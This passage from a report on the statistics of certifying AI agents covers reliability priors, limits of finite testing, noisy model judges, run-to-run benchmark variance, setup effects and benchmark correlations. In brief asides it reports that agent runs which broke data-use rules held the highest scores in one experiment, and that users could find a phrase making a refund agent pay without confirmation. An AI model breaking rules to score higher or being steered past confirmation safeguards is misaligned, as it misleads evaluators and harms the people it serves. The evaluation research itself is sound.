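Suppose the refund agent's target is one unconfirmed refund in 100,000 conversations and the limit is still one in 1,000. If the shop is 90% confident before testing that the agent meets the target, it needs 755 clean conversations, about a quarter of the original 2,995, but at 10% confidence it needs about 5,190.

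Most of the saving comes from the 90% figure, so the shop has to justify it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple safety mechanism without machine learning could provide that justification. The shop could add ordinary code that blocks every payment until the customer presses a "confirm" button. Engineers can inspect and test a few dozen lines of code much more thoroughly than they can a language model.

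The benefit disappears once failures occur, because they count heavily against the belief that the system is exceptionally safe. In an example with 43 deaths, Zhao and colleagues' method required 79 billion miles even with the 90% belief, compared with 5 billion for Kalra and Paddock's method.

The same approach can be used to calculate how much more testing a system needs after a change. Suppose a car has driven 69 million clean miles and the developer releases a new version. If the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is no worse, the new version needs about 19 million more clean miles. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs 170 million, more than the original version needed. Moving the same car to another city requires the same additional mileage. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) takes a related approach that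 gives less weight to evidence from the old conditions.

Littlewood and Strigini doubted that developers could usually justify strong prior beliefs. If a development method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, and nothing else is known about it, their formula gives the next system an 11/12 chance of success. An 8% chance of failure is far too high for an aircraft. They also examined mathematical proofs, which apply to a formal description of a program and so cannot show that the description matches the real world.

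Another option they discussed was to design the surroundings so that nobody has to rely on the software being extremely reliable. Under British nuclear guidelines at the time, nobody could assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate safety mechanisms. The shop's payment block works the same way. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) adds that a claim of dependability has to be explicit, because no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions.

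Other engineers think reliability can be quantified more often than this suggests. Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, denied that they had ever set a universal limit. In their view, the limit depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing someone can pay for.

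The remaining option is to keep collecting evidence after release. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot studies and rules that regulators revise as results arrive. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives about a 91% chance that 3,000 clean conversations will be followed by another 300, but only a 50% chance that they will be followed by another 3,000. A cautious shop would therefore expand its pilot in steps that are small relative to the number of clean conversations so far. This approach suits refunds, where an early failure costs money, but it is much harder to defend when the first failure could kill someone.

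### From tested tasks to untested ones

The clean-record formula covers one stream of tasks. Certificates often make broader claims, for example that an agent works in every country where a company trades, or that it never breaks a rule. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) studies when a limited number of tests can support such claims. It defines a capability as a property of a model's behavior over a whole family of tasks, including untested ones.

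The first limit concerns average performance in several environments. Suppose a company has m shops and wants to estimate each shop's failure rate to within ε. If the shops have nothing in common, the company can't use results from one to estimate another's failure rate, so it needs on the order of m/ε² tests in total. With 20 shops and a margin of five percentage points, m/ε² is 8,000, compared with 400 for one shop (the exact numbers also depend on a constant and the confidence level). Looking only for the worst shop doesn't reduce the number of tests, because any shop could be the worst.

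The company can do better if the shops receive similar requests. It draws tests from a common pool and, for each shop, gives more weight to the results on requests that are more frequent there than in the pool. The cost depends on how far the shops differ from the pool. For a shop with request frequencies p(z) and a pool with frequencies q(z), the difference is

χ² = Σ p(z)² / q(z) − 1

The company chooses the pool that makes the largest of these values as small as possible. Wu and colleagues call the result the χ²-radius, V, and show that the number of tests needed is at most on the order of

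(1 + V) × log(m/δ) / ε²

where δ is the accepted chance of error.

Suppose the 20 shops all handle ordinary returns and gift returns, in mixes from 70:30 to 30:70. With a 50:50 pool, V is at most 0.16, so apart from the logarithm, covering 20 shops takes only slightly more tests than covering one. If each shop instead has its own kind of request that no other shop receives, V is 19, and 1 + V is again the full factor of 20. The method assumes that the company knows each shop's mix in advance. Wu and colleagues leave open the common case in which it doesn't.

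Choosing test questions adaptively can also reduce the number needed, but the reduction is small compared with the gaps in the aviation examples. *Cer-Eval* (2025) reports using 20% to 40% fewer questions on various benchmarks, with 95% confidence intervals.

Rules that must hold every time are a different matter. Here Wu and colleagues prove an impossibility result for a simple kind of program, a Boolean circuit, which takes a string of n bits and outputs 0 or 1. An output of 1 stands for a failure. The tester can choose any inputs, and can choose each one after seeing the earlier results, but cannot look inside. The goal is to estimate the number of failing inputs to within M, using T tests. If

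T × (2M + 1) ≤ 2^(n − 2)

then no testing strategy can do this with a success rate of two thirds for every circuit up to a given size, even if that size limit grows only in proportion to n.

To prove this, suppose a coin flip chooses between a perfect program and one that fails on a randomly placed block of 2M + 1 consecutive inputs. The tester's T inputs hit the block with probability at most a quarter. Otherwise, both programs pass every test and the tester has to guess. No single estimate of the number of failing inputs is within M of both 0 and 2M + 1, so the tester is wrong at least three eighths of the time. Such a flaw is also easy to hide, because the program only has to check whether the input lies between two numbers.

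There are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit inputs. After a million tests, the tester can't reliably distinguish a perfect program from one that fails on about 275,000 of them. This is consistent with the clean-record formula, by which a million clean random tests show that fewer than about three inputs in a million fail. Three in a million of 1.1 trillion is more than three million inputs, so a program with a low failure rate can still break the rule.

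A low failure rate in testing is enough if requests arrive at random, but it may not be if customers look for failures. Someone who discovers a phrase that makes the agent pay without confirmation can use it every day and tell others, and the agent will soon fail much more often in use than it did in the test.

The impossibility result doesn't cover every kind of program. A parity function checks whether a chosen set of input bits contains an odd number of ones. Any incorrect parity function disagrees with the correct one on exactly half of all inputs, so 20 random tests would miss the error about once in a million times. Certification is possible here because the program is known to be a parity function, which rules out errors that affect only a few inputs. Wu and colleagues expect impossibility results like theirs to extend to neural networks, though their proof is for circuits. A certifier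 can therefore use tests to support a claim of "fewer than one unconfirmed refund in a thousand conversations of this kind", but a claim of "never" requires something like the payment block, whose structure engineers can examine.

### When the grader makes mistakes

Long tests are now cheap to run. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that confidence is then limited by whether the test software and the grader can be trusted. People can't read every conversation in a test of 10,000, so developers often use a language model to grade them.

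Suppose the refund agent handles 10,000 sessions and does something harmful in 0.1% of them, or 10 sessions. The judge catches 90% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. It therefore produces about 9 true flags and 200 false ones, so only about one flag in 23 is correct. Counting every flag as a failure would give a failure rate of 2.1%, about 21 times the real one.

A clean-record test is hopeless with this judge, since even a flawless agent would collect about 60 flags in 2,995 sessions. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, correct for the judge's mistakes instead. They assume that the agent is unsafe, with a true failure rate of at least α, and certify it only if the results would be unlikely under that assumption. The judge's catch rate is TPR (the true positive rate) and its false-alarm rate is FPR (the false positive rate). An agent exactly at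 the limit would then have a flagged share of

α' = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α

If the limit is 0.5%, α' is 0.02 + 0.88 × 0.005, or 2.44%. The agent's true rate of 0.1% is below the limit, so its expected share, 2.09%, is below α'.

The tester still has to allow for chance, and for not knowing the judge's error rates exactly. Feng and colleagues estimate these rates from a calibration set, a smaller group of sessions that people have labelled. The agent passes if its flagged share is below

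α' − 1.645 × √[α'(1 − α')/n_J + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀]

The number 1.645 sets the chance of certifying an unsafe agent at about 5%. The three terms under the square root are the uncertainty from the n_J judged sessions, from estimating the catch rate on n₁ harmful sessions, and from estimating the false-alarm rate on n₀ harmless sessions.

If the tester knew the judge's error rates exactly, the cut-off would be 2.19% and the agent would pass with its expected result of 2.09%. If the tester instead estimated those rates from a calibration set of 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless sessions, the cut-off would drop to 1.67% and the agent would fail, even if the estimates happened to be correct. Almost all the added uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, because an error of half a percentage point in that rate is as large as the limit. The tester would need about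 8,900 labelled harmless sessions for the expected result to pass.

At that point, it is easier to do without the judge. If people label 598 randomly chosen sessions and find no harm, the clean-record formula already supports a limit of 0.5%. This agent would have a 55% chance of passing. Feng and colleagues derive a condition for when the judge improves on human labels alone:

(TPR − FPR)² > [α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/R + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/(1 − R)] / [R(1 − R)]

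where R is the agent's true failure rate. For the refund agent, the left side is 0.77 and the right side is about 22, so the judge makes matters worse. If the agent failed in 20% of sessions and the limit were 25%, the right side would be 0.26 and the same judge would help. Feng and colleagues used a 25% limit in their simulations, and found that good judges raised the chance of certifying a safe model. Their method relies on normal approximations, which they warn may be inaccurate for rare failures, and the 5% error rate is exact only as the datasets become large.

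A tester can learn more from the same judge by having people check every session it flags. In the refund example, they read 209 sessions and find the 9 harmful ones, which removes the false alarms but not the misses. If the judge caught 90 of 100 known harmful sessions in calibration, then at 95% confidence the agent's true failure rate is at most about 0.21%, well below the 0.5% limit. This takes a little over 300 human labels, but the result depends on the 100 known failures resembling the ones the agent will produce. If the judge can't detect some new kind of harm, nobody will read those sessions, and the 0.21% will be too low.

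## Repeated-run experiments: how much scores change, by task

The refund example used invented variances. Several teams have measured real ones, either by running the same system many times on the same test or by changing one part of the test setup while keeping the system the same. Much of this work studies coding agents, because a program can grade their output and each repeat requires only computing.

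### Ten runs of the same coding test

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source software projects. Automated tests decide whether an agent's fix works. They paired three open-weight models with two agent programs at two temperatures, and ran each combination ten times on all 500 issues. Within each combination, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. If a developer runs each version of an agent once and reports a gain of two or three points, the gain may be due to chance alone.

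Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token, which is a word or part of a word. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the likeliest token, but repeated runs still give different results because computers round their calculations, and the rounding depends on the hardware and on which other requests the server is handling. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a small rounding difference can change which one the model picks. In one setup, lowering the temperature to zero cut the score of the model DeepSWE-preview from 31.4% to 20.4%, but the standard deviation between runs stayed at one percentage point.

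One early difference can change whether a run passes. In two runs on the same issue in the web framework Django, the model Qwen3-32B wrote the same 93 tokens at temperature zero. It then wrote "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other, which led to different first searches. The first run put the new code in the wrong place and failed, while the second found the right place and passed.

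Repeated runs also show how much of the variance in scores is due to luck. If Devstral-2, the strongest of the three models, had the same 63.5% chance of fixing every issue, its scores would vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. The measured figure was 1.1. Squaring the ratio of the measured figure to the expected one gives the share of the variance due to luck within runs, about a quarter. The other three quarters arise because some issues are much easier for the model than others. For DeepSWE-preview with the second agent program, luck accounts for about half. Ten runs give only rough estimates of these shares, but repetition can reduce only the variance due to luck. Running the 500 issues ten times would therefore reduce Devstral-2's standard error on new issues only from 2.2 points to 1.9.

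Repeated runs are much more useful for comparing agents on the same 500 issues. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, an 80% chance of detecting a gain requires only one run of each agent for a ten-point gain, about 9 for a two-point gain, and 36 for a one-point gain.

Success rates also depend heavily on how many attempts an agent gets. DeepSWE-preview fixed 34.4% of issues on an average attempt and 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% on all five. *SWE Atlas* (2026) shows a similar gap on other kinds of coding work, with scores two to three times as high when at least one of three attempts must pass as when all three must.

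### Steady averages, unsteady tasks

An average score can stay almost constant while many individual results change. *WatchPoint* (2026), a benchmark of web-development projects, includes two configurations that differ only after an agent's first attempt has failed. The first attempts therefore run under identical conditions, again at temperature zero. With one model, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) passed in one run and failed in the other. With another model, the share was 12.7%, and the score on one project fell from 60% to 25% between the runs.

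These percentages can be converted into the variances from measurement theory. If an agent passes a task with probability p, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the run variance. The *WatchPoint* figures therefore give a run variance of about 0.06. The SWE-bench figures give about 0.06 for Devstral-2 and 0.11 for DeepSWE-preview, so the 0.10 in the refund example was realistic for a coding agent.

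*AgentLens* (2026) ran one mid-range coding agent five times and got an average score of 67.28 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 0.94. But the agent had mixed results on 16 of the 32 scenarios, while it passed 15 every time and failed one every time. About 60% of the variance in the score came from whether the agent reached a correct final state, and much less came from the model that graded its work. The study chose a mid-range agent to expose this variation, since a very strong or very weak one would probably have fewer mixed results.

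Newer models' scores may vary less between runs, but the evidence is limited. *EvoWeb* (2026) ran several current models three times on 32 web applications. The standard deviation of the grade was 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 and about 0.025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. The average grades of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 differed by 0.001, far too little to rank them. With only three runs, the 95% interval for a standard deviation extends from about half the estimate to six times it, so Fable 5's lower variation could be partly luck.

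For agents that operate office software, the available figures are extreme cases. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one model scored 0.80 on an expense-claim task in its first run and 0.10 in its third. Another model scored 0.10 in all three. The benchmark's developers picked this task to illustrate the problem, so it shows how much scores can change between runs but not how common such large changes are.

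### One task, 584 attempts

A company that uses an agent often cares about one recurring job, and about how good the result is as well as whether it passes. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave coding agents the same job 584 times. The job was to improve a working program that predicts late flights from eight facts, such as the carrier and the route. The researchers scored each resulting program on a million flights that no agent had seen. The score, AUC, is the chance that the program ranks a randomly chosen late flight as more likely to be late than a randomly chosen punctual one.

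The main comparison covered six pairings of three agent programs with two models, each run 52 times. The median pairing's standard deviation was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. Scoring added little noise, about 0.0005. When two pairings were compared using three runs each, the worse one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Ranking the agents properly would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

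In another comparison, a larger model from the same family scored 0.0091 higher on average. With so many runs this was a clear improvement, but if each model had been run only once, the smaller one would have scored higher 28% of the time.

Choosing the best result is much easier than ranking the agents. The researchers first rejected programs that had broken the rules on data use, then used a separate set of flights to choose the best of three attempts. This raised the typical score by 0.0081. Only 10 of the 312 runs in the main comparison broke the rules, but they included the seven highest scores. A company that kept the top result without this check could therefore end up with a program that broke the rules.

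All 584 runs used one task and one set of flight records, so the exact numbers may not apply to other tasks or data. The programs also kept only a third of their improvement on flights from the following year, a weakness that more repeats on the original flights would not have revealed.

### Separating questions from luck

Question-and-answer benchmarks have the same two sources of variation as coding tests. In the NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) tested 22 leading language models on three benchmarks. GPQA-Diamond has difficult science questions, BIG-Bench Hard has reasoning tasks, and Global-MMLU Lite has knowledge questions in many languages.

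The report distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the benchmark's own questions, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider set of questions they resemble. As discussed earlier, the first treats the items as fixed and the second treats them as a sample. The two estimates are similar, but generalized accuracy has the larger error, so some pairs of models differ significantly only in benchmark accuracy.

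The usual standard error, which is the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of questions, is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy. A tester who uses it for a fixed set of questions will therefore understate how precisely the test measured accuracy on that set.

NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, describes two BIG-Bench Hard tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. "Penguins in a Table" consists of word problems about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies" consists of arguments that the models must judge as logically valid or invalid. Scores on the same question varied less from run to run on the table task than on the logic task, but scores varied more from one question to another.

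This trade-off follows from arithmetic. A pass-or-fail result with an average of 0.83 has a variance of 0.83 × 0.17, or about 0.14, whatever the task. If less of that variance comes from luck, more must come from differences between questions. A tester who ran the same number of questions from each task once would see two equal scores with equal error bars. Repeating the runs would reduce the error in the logic score more, while reducing the error in the table score would mostly require new questions.

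Keller and colleagues separate the two parts with a generalized linear mixed model, a regression that, like item response theory, estimates both each question's difficulty and each model's ability. It gives narrower intervals than simple averaging but requires more assumptions about the data, only some of which a tester can check. Their analysis also showed that the question writers' difficulty labels on GPQA-Diamond were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models, which is a reason for caution when selecting items by hand.

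None of this covers agents. "Similar questions" means questions like those in the benchmark, so a model's generalized accuracy on exam questions doesn't measure its accuracy on customers' questions.

### More accurate but not much steadier

Rabanser and colleagues asked whether newer agents have become more consistent as they have become more accurate. Their team's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes 14 models and more than 500 benchmark runs. The version of the study published later that year covers 15 models released between early 2024 and May 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model made five attempts at each of 165 tasks from GAIA, which requires web browsing, file handling and reasoning over several steps, and 26 tasks from the airline half of τ-bench.

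The study divides system reliability into four dimensions with twelve metrics:

- Consistency has four metrics. They cover whether the agent gets the same result each time, takes the same kinds of action, takes them in the same order, and uses similar amounts of time and money.
- Robustness has three. The testers reworded the instructions, made a fifth of tool calls fail, and changed data formats, so that "14:00:00" might become "2:00 PM". Each metric is the accuracy after the change divided by the accuracy before it, with a maximum of 1.
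- Predictability also has three. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and the testers compared the ratings with the results.
- Safety has two. A language model read the transcripts for broken rules, such as a wrong refund, and rated the harm.

The overall reliability score is the average of the first three dimensions. It excludes safety because averaging could hide a rare disaster among many harmless runs.

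Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only a little, with a moderate gain on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

Technical faults were less of a problem than the testers expected. Most models coped well with failed tool calls and changed formats, but on GAIA several lost a lot of accuracy when a request was merely reworded. On τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, most leading models handled rewording well. These agents have only a few possible actions, so a slight misunderstanding does less damage than in an open-ended web search.

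Newer models' confidence ratings were closer to their actual success rates, most clearly in the Claude family. On GAIA, however, newer models were no better at predicting which tasks they would fail. For example, if a shop's refund agent is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence on every request, the shop can't use those ratings to decide which requests a person should check.

Faulty test items distorted some of these measurements. The study used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. Accuracy was higher on the 26 clean tasks than on the full set, and predictability and safety were better for almost every agent. A wrong answer key makes an agent look overconfident when it solves a task and says so. Consistency and robustness did not improve reliably, as expected, since an agent can fail a faulty item the same way every time.

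The metrics also have weaknesses. Readers found a mistake in an earlier version's outcome-consistency calculation, and the team corrected it. The current formula still overstates the consistency of erratic agents when there are few runs. An item that an agent passes half the time should score 0, but with five runs it scores 0.2 on average. The robustness ratio errs in the other direction because it is capped at 1. It counts chance losses of accuracy but not chance gains, so even a perfectly robust agent will usually score a little below 1. With 26 tasks, one changed result moves a run's accuracy by almost four percentage points.

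Rabanser and colleagues also answer two objections to their approach. The first is that a sufficiently capable agent would be reliable anyway, so measuring reliability separately is pointless. They agree that this holds for an agent that is always right, but current agents are far from that on realistic tasks. An agent with 95% accuracy cannot score below 0.81 for outcome consistency, whereas one with 50% accuracy can score anything from 0 to 1. The second objection is that consistency is not always desirable, for instance in a brainstorming tool. They reply that users should weight the dimensions to suit the application. No single overall score can therefore serve as a pass mark for every product.

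The evidence is limited to two benchmarks, with one test setup for each. The testers also set the temperature to zero where they could, which may have made the agents look more reliable than they are at the settings that maximise accuracy.

### Which benchmarks separate one model from another

Model developers have a related problem. They train small models on different data, test them, and use the best recipe for an expensive large model. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, examined 30 benchmarks with 375 open-weight models to find out which tests support that choice. They compare how far apart the models' scores are with how much one model's score moves near the end of its training:

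signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score

noise = standard deviation of one model's last few scores / their average

Noise is the variation in score between a model's last checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. Suppose a group of models averages 50%, with scores from 40% to 60%. The signal is the 20-point range divided by the average, or 0.4. If one model's last checkpoints average 50% with a standard deviation of one point, the noise is 1 divided by 50, or 0.02, and the signal-to-noise ratio is 20.

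For models with a billion parameters, small by current standards, the ratio was 27.9 on the trivia test TriviaQA, 23.8 on the reading test SQuAD and 21.0 on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions. It was 9.8 on MMLU. The lowest ratios were 1.2 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 1.9 on the harder Minerva MATH and 2.0 on the programming test MBPP. On GSM8K, the scores of still smaller models correctly predicted which of two billion-parameter models would do better only 46% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss.

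The low ratios are due more to the small models than to the mathematics tests, because a model that can solve hardly any of the problems gets a score that is mostly luck. When Heineman and colleagues measured the probability the model assigned to the correct answer, instead of whether its answer was right, the ratio on MBPP rose from 2.0 to 41.8.

Across benchmarks, the ratio explained about 63% of the variation in how often small models predicted the right order. It is a useful but imperfect guide: SQuAD had the second-highest of the ratios above, yet small models predicted the order correctly on it only 60% of the time. The ratio also depends on the two most extreme models in the group, so one unusually bad model can make a benchmark look better at separating the rest than it is.

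Smaller tests were sometimes better. Using 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects gave a higher ratio than using all of them, and raised the share of correct predictions by 2.6 percentage points. The earlier advice to add items assumes that new items are as good as the old ones. A certifier should still be wary of dropping subjects this way, because a subset that separates models well may no longer test everything the certificate is meant to cover.

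The noise in this study comes from further training. Someone certifying a fixed version of an agent needs to know how much scores vary when that same version is run repeatedly, and neither kind of noise can be used to estimate the other without evidence that they are similar.

### Changing the test setup

Some of the largest score changes come from setup details that a published result may not mention. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) replaced the answer letters A to D in MMLU with other symbols and found lower accuracy in most models. Yi-6B fell from about 61% to 48%. The models were small by today's standards, and the result may not hold for current ones.

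An agent's score can depend on the computer it runs on. Terminal-Bench gives agents tasks to complete by typing commands, and recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six different resource settings, with the same Claude model and everything else fixed. The score was six percentage points higher with no limits than with the recommended amounts strictly enforced.

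Raising the resource limits from the recommended amounts to three times those amounts cut failures caused by the computer system from 5.8% of tasks to 2.1%. The score did not clearly change, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, crashes fell by only another 1.6 percentage points, but the score rose by almost four points because the agent could now use methods that had been impossible before. On one statistics task, for example, some models begin by installing large software packages, which exhausts a small memory allowance before they have written any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and need much less memory, so a strict limit tests how economically a model uses resources as well as its skill.

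The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten attempts each. Anthropic recommends being sceptical of gaps of less than three points between agents until their setups are known to match. It also noticed that scores seemed to vary with the time of day, probably because of server traffic, but did not measure this.

Benchmark developers have begun to respond. The Terminal-Bench team used Anthropic's method to reset the limits in version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0. According to *DeltaSelect* (2026), the leaderboard for version 2.1 requires at least five public attempts at each task. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports results for each combination of model and agent program because the program can greatly affect the results.

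A setup can also help one model more than another, which can change how they rank. Cursor, which sells a coding agent, reran SWE-bench Multilingual in a stricter setup that blocked internet access and hid the later history of each project, where agents can sometimes find the answer. Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point, while Opus 4.8 Max lost 9.1 points.

The clearest recent case of scores changing with the test setup is ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the same model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup, where it carried forward only the notes it chose to keep. It scored 99.9% in the "provider adapter" setup, where the software preserved its earlier reasoning and condensed long conversations. The adapter setup also cost less, at $19,000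 compared with $26,000.

The newer GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100%, but only with the adapter, as Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports.

The two GPT-6 Astra scores come from different setups, not repeated runs of the same one, so they do not show how much luck contributed. The standard run also used maximum reasoning effort, while the adapter run used a lower setting (EconoTimes, 2026). More effort would normally help, so this is unlikely to explain the standard run's lower score. An earlier experiment suggests that memory was the cause. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that gain for GPT-5.6 Sol with retained reasoning and condensed conversations enabled.

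Both scores can be correct. The standard setup gives every model the same simple software, so it suits comparisons between models. The adapter is closer to how a customer would use OpenAI's model through its own software, so it suits decisions about that product. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the 99.9% figure. A certificate based on that figure would have to name the adapter as part of the certified system, and a buyer who ran the model without the adapter could not rely on the certificate.

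### Measured variation by capability

The experiments used different models and scales, so these figures cannot be used to rank capabilities by how stable their scores are. The last column lists what each experiment did not measure.

| Capability | Study | Measured variation | Main source | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing software issues | Bjarnason and colleagues | 2.2 to 6.0 points between the best and worst of ten runs | Luck in each run | Leading models |
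| Working in a terminal | Anthropic | 6 points between the strictest and loosest limits | Memory and processing power | Careful tests of other companies' models |
| Building web applications | *WatchPoint* | 11.5% to 12.7% of tasks change result between two runs | Luck in each run | More than two runs of each task |
| Improving a prediction program | Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka | Standard deviation of 0.0107 AUC, against 0.0095 between the best and worst pairings | Luck in each run | Other tasks |
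| Using office software | *SaaS-Bench* | 0.10 to 0.80 on one selected task | Luck in each run | Typical variation over all tasks |
| Customer service | Rabanser and colleagues | Modest consistency of results over five runs | Luck in each run | A large set of sound items |
| Interactive puzzles | ARC Prize | 37 points between two setups for GPT-6 Astra | What the setup lets the model remember | Repeated runs of each setup |
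| Multiple-choice knowledge | *When Benchmarks are Targets* | About 13 points for one small model | Answer labels | Current models |
| Short reasoning questions | NIST | Two tasks with equal averages but different consistency | Relatively more luck in logic, more difference between questions in tables | Tasks that need tools |
| Mathematics | Heineman and colleagues | Signal-to-noise ratio of 1.2 to 1.9 for small models | Changes late in training | Repeated runs of finished models |
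| Honesty, and help with weapons | None of these | Not measured | Unknown | Repeated runs of any kind |

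## Correlations between benchmarks: whether a score on one capability predicts another

Nobody can test an AI system on everything its users might ask of it. If agents that code well also handled refunds well and told customers the truth, a certifier could test only coding and certify all three. The range of capabilities a certificate can cover therefore depends on how strongly scores on different benchmarks correlate, and on why they do.

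### One factor behind many scores

Researchers start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Factor analysis looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that would explain why the columns correlate. With a single factor, a model's standardised score on benchmark j is

score = λ_j × g + remainder

where g is the model's level on the factor and λ_j, the loading, is how strongly the benchmark depends on it. Two benchmarks with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. When nearly every benchmark has a high loading on the same factor, researchers call it a general factor. The idea comes from research on human intelligence, but *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) stresses that the analogy is mathematical rather than cognitive.

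A single general factor accounts for most of the variance in language models' benchmark scores, compared with 40% to 60% typically in human tests. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 96 model configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks in a July 2026 snapshot of a public leaderboard. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, at 0.79 on average, and one factor accounted for 79% of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70%. *AGC-Bench* (2026) attributes 81.5% to one factor even across six kinds of creative work. The highest figure, 90%, is from *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which used only 19 models and five benchmarks.

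These percentages overstate how well one test can substitute for another. If two benchmarks correlate at 0.79, predicting one from the other has a typical error of √(1 − 0.79²), or 61% of the standard deviation. Zhu did better by averaging all the other benchmarks, which reduced the typical error on four benchmarks of paid work and tool use to 47%. If models' scores on such a benchmark had a standard deviation of 15 points, the typical error would be about seven points. That is accurate enough to tell a strong model from a weak one, but not to replace a test that has a pass mark.

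Some pairs of tasks correlate much less than average. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, compared 19 reasoning tasks and found a correlation of 0.93 between two tasks that involve looking up attributes in a list, but only 0.11 between a sports task and a logic puzzle about liars.

Longer tests don't remove this limit. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes a "bifactor" model, which splits each result into a general part, a part specific to the benchmark, and noise. Suppose that in each of two benchmarks, these account for 49%, 25% and 26% of the variance on a single item. Adding items averages out the noise but not the specific part, because all of a benchmark's items share it. The correlation between the two benchmarks therefore can't exceed 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.25), or about 0.66.

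### Size, date and the analyst's choices

A general factor is a pattern in scores that several things could produce. One is model size, since larger models tend to do better on everything. In Kearns's data, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared, and a curve based on the number of parameters explained about 47% of the variation in that factor. Controlling for size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains only part of the overlap.

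Developers of leading models rarely publish parameter counts, so Zhu used release dates instead. Release date explained about half the variation in the general factor. Adjusting for it reduced the factor's share of common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for the reduction ran from −5 to 33 percentage points, so the true effect could be zero or very large.

The reason two benchmarks correlate matters to a buyer. Suppose developers raise both coding and refund-handling scores by ten points a year, but the two scores are unrelated among models released in the same year. Coding scores will predict refund scores well across several years of models, but a shop choosing between two models released last month would learn nothing about refunds from their coding scores.

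The number of factors also depends on how the analyst treats the data. Kearns's analysis included model size as a cause of ability and stretched the scale near the lowest and highest possible scores. This replaced the dominant factor with three, which held 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. Stretching the scale without including size gave almost the same split, so the size term doesn't explain the change. In Zhu's data, a similar transformation had the opposite effect and raised the first factor's share to 92%.

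Zhu also tested whether the four benchmarks of paid work and tool use measure something the other benchmarks do not. Under a rule fixed in advance, they did not form a separate factor. Yet a three-factor summary of the other benchmarks predicted scores on them slightly better than a simple average did, explaining 81% of the variance instead of 77%. The three-factor summary did better with linear prediction methods, which fitted best, but the simple average did better with methods based on decision trees. Each prediction could also draw on the other three work benchmarks, so the study does not show how well academic tests alone would predict performance in a new field of work.

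### When the format matters more than the trait

Benchmarks can also correlate because they have the same format. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a check for this, the multitrait-multimethod matrix, in which researchers measure several traits, each with the same set of methods. Suppose a tester measures agents' knowledge of shop policy and their honesty, each with both a multiple-choice quiz and conversations that a language model grades. The correlations below are invented, and those in brackets are between two runs of the same test.

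| | Policy, quiz | Honesty, quiz | Policy, conversation | Honesty, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, quiz | (0.90) | | | |
| Honesty, quiz | 0.70 | (0.85) | | |
| Policy, conversation | 0.45 | 0.25 | (0.85) | |
| Honesty, conversation | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.65 | (0.80) |

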